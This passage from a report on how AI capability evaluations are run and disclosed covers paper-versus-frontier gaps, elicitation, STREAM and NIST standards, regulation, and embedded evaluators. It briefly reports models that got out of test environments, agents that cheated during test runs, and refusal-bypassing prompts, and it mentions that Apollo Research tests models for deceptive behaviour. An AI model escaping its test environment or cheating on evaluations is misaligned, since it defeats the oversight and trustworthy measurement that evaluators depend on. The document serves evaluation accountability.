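The median gap was 10.45 points and was growing by about 4 points a year. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, 10.45 points is about nine months of progress. The time from the test to publication, and from publication until somebody reads the paper, adds to this.

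The size of the gap depends heavily on the test dates, though. Only 18.4% of the full-text papers state when the researchers ran their tests, and Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate the date for the others. Among the 746 papers that give a date and test a model on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points, or about three months. This may be because researchers who report dates are also more careful to test recent models, or because many of the estimated dates are too late, so that old tests were compared with models that did not yet exist. Papers lag behind the best models either way, but the gap may well be smaller than 10.45 points.

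Gringras and Salahshoor point out that a paper's conclusion is not necessarily wrong because the model it tested was behind the frontier. If a paper reports that a model can't diagnose a rare disease, the best model available at the time might have failed too. Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat any of the tests, so they don't know how many of the papers' conclusions would change with a newer model.

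The gap also doesn't measure elicitation, meaning how well a test draws out what the model can do. A paper that tests the best available model with one plain prompt and no tools has a gap of zero, even if a browser would have doubled the score. Gringras and Salahshoor looked at elicitation separately by checking what the papers disclose. Of the full-text articles on models with a reasoning mode, 21.2% state whether it was on. The share is 2.2% in the abstracts, which are all that many readers see. They also estimate that 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models tested.

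Small omissions could add up to a large one. If nine choices, such as the model tier, the tools and the scaffold, each preserved 90% of the best possible performance, and their effects were independent, 0.9⁹, or about 39%, would remain. Gringras and Salahshoor also work out an example from published scores in which only 12% remains. They acknowledge that the effects are not independent and that some comparisons change the model along with the aid. For example, the step meant to isolate the scaffold also replaces Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The 12% is an illustration of how losses can compound, not a measurement.

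### Standards for reporting

Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist for papers that test an existing model on a practical task. They want journals to enforce it and funders to make grants conditional on disclosure. Funders would also provide access to the models, since some researchers may be testing a cheap model only because they can't afford a better one.

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society before writing *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for developers' own safety reports. It has 28 criteria in six groups, which cover the threat, the design and grading of the test, elicitation, the model's performance, the baseline and the interpretation. A report gets one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies. The information has to be in the report itself, so a developer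 can't get credit for a human baseline that appears only in the paper that introduced the benchmark.

Several criteria concern aids directly. The report should identify the model version, the active safeguards and the elicitation techniques, and give results under alternative conditions. If the developer tested only an earlier version, the report should estimate how much the released version differs. McCaslin and colleagues also want developers to state which scores would show that a dangerous capability is present or absent, and whether they chose those scores before the test. OpenAI would not meet this criterion for gpt-oss because it did not publish its thresholds, an omission METR complained about. Readers would also need to know any safety margin the developer adds to the score.

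McCaslin and colleagues found that a few sentences are enough to meet many of STREAM's criteria. But STREAM grades only the reporting, so a developer can get a perfect score by fully describing a badly designed test. The first version covers benchmarks in chemistry and biology. Much of it would also apply to tests of agents, but its summary checklist has no separate entries for the token budget, feedback during a run, or runs in which the agent cheated.

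The US standards institute, NIST, has drafted broader guidance, NIST AI 800-2, which is meant to make benchmark results in any subject more valid, transparent and reproducible. NIST announced the draft in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* and took comments until 31 March 2026. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) notes that the draft's practices are voluntary and points NIST to research on how reliable agents are.

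NIST's draft explains how to conduct a benchmark test, while STREAM gives outsiders a way to grade the report a developer writes afterwards. Neither was written mainly for agents. The International Network's best-practice document, NAAIMES (2026), excludes agents because their scaffolds, reliability and test environments raise further problems. It refers evaluators to NIST's draft and METR's protocol instead.

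### What laws and company policies require

Annex XIII of the EU's AI Act lists what the European Commission considers when it decides whether to classify a general-purpose model as a systemic risk, including benchmark results, the model's autonomy and the tools it has access to. An evaluator who tests the model without those tools would therefore give the Commission an incomplete picture, although the annex does not prescribe how to test with them.

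The elicitation rules in the EU's Code of Practice, described earlier, are much more specific. The Code is a voluntary way to show compliance with the Act. Signatories send the Commission's AI Office a detailed report on each model, but need to publish only a summary, and only where necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The Code also calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators, but Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that it doesn't specify what that means in practice.

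California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for assessing catastrophic risks and to follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their assessments and of outside evaluators' role in them. They may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security. The law sets no minimum for elicitation or tools, so a developer could comply whether it spent a day or three months on elicitation.

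That leaves much of the detail to the companies' own policies. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 calls for tests that approximate everything the relevant adversary could get out of the model, using the best available scaffolds and a version that hardly ever refuses. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2025 similarly called for testing models without safety training and considering what attackers could gain from scaffolds, fine-tuning and expert prompts. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 made a weaker commitment, to "seek" to equip the model with "appropriate" scaffolds and other aids.

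Companies can rewrite these policies whenever they like, and all three have done so more than once. A report should therefore name the version that applied to the test, because "our framework" may refer to a different version a year later.

### How much should evaluators publish?

The most serious reason for developers and evaluators to keep some details private is to prevent misuse. A sample question about a dangerous pathogen, or a prompt that reliably gets past a model's refusals, could help the people the test is meant to guard against. Another reason is to protect trade secrets. *AI system access for researchers and other third parties*, from NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, warns that outside access can endanger both trade secrets and the controls against misuse, although a controlled programming interface reduces the risk.

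Secrecy also protects the tests from leaks. A developer who sees the held-out questions could train on them, even by accident. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) observe in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that evaluators therefore need privacy from developers, just as developers need it from evaluators.

These are good reasons to withhold sample questions, transcripts, prompts and sometimes scaffold code, but not the rest of the report. The good report on model K reveals no puzzles or methods of attack, and only the published scaffold code could contain a trade secret. A developer can hardly cite the danger of misuse to justify omitting the model version, the budget, the number of runs and the confidence interval.

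The harder dispute is about verification. The items in that table are enough for someone who only wants to interpret a score, but someone who doubts it needs the transcripts and the tasks. Holz, in *Who checks what AI can do?*, cites recent cases in which developers disclosed that their models had got out of test environments. He credits the companies for reporting them, but nobody outside could have discovered, reproduced or verified what happened. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has a similar objection to a US government framework for evaluating models. The government reportedly intends to keep the criteria, the evaluators and the reasoning secret, so outsiders would be unable to check the results.

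STREAM proposes that developers leave dangerous details out of the public report but show them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and include a statement from that body in the report. Readers then have to trust that body, because they can't check the details themselves.

In September 2026, leading developers promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. That access would not be enough on its own, as the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) suggests. Even if an evaluator can read every transcript in the company, readers can't weigh the evaluator's work unless the evaluator has the time to do it properly and the freedom to publish it.

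In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, proposes that developers make specific safety claims and that evaluators try to verify or refute each one and report publicly. It warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions.

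More than 100 researchers and others signed *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum. It calls for evaluators to have full editorial control, to disclose their methods, findings and terms of access, and to accept no payment that depends on what they find. METR's review of the gpt-oss tests would not have met the first condition, because OpenAI had the right to approve the review before publication. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends detailed public reports at least every three months.

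OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September.

Apollo's proposal would suit tests with tools well. Suppose a developer claims that its model can't complete a dangerous task even with a browser, a code interpreter and 50 million tokens. An embedded evaluator could run the test with other scaffolds and more tokens, read the transcripts, and publish the set-ups, the number of runs and the scores. The task could stay secret, and readers would still learn how hard someone other than the developer had tried to disprove the claim.
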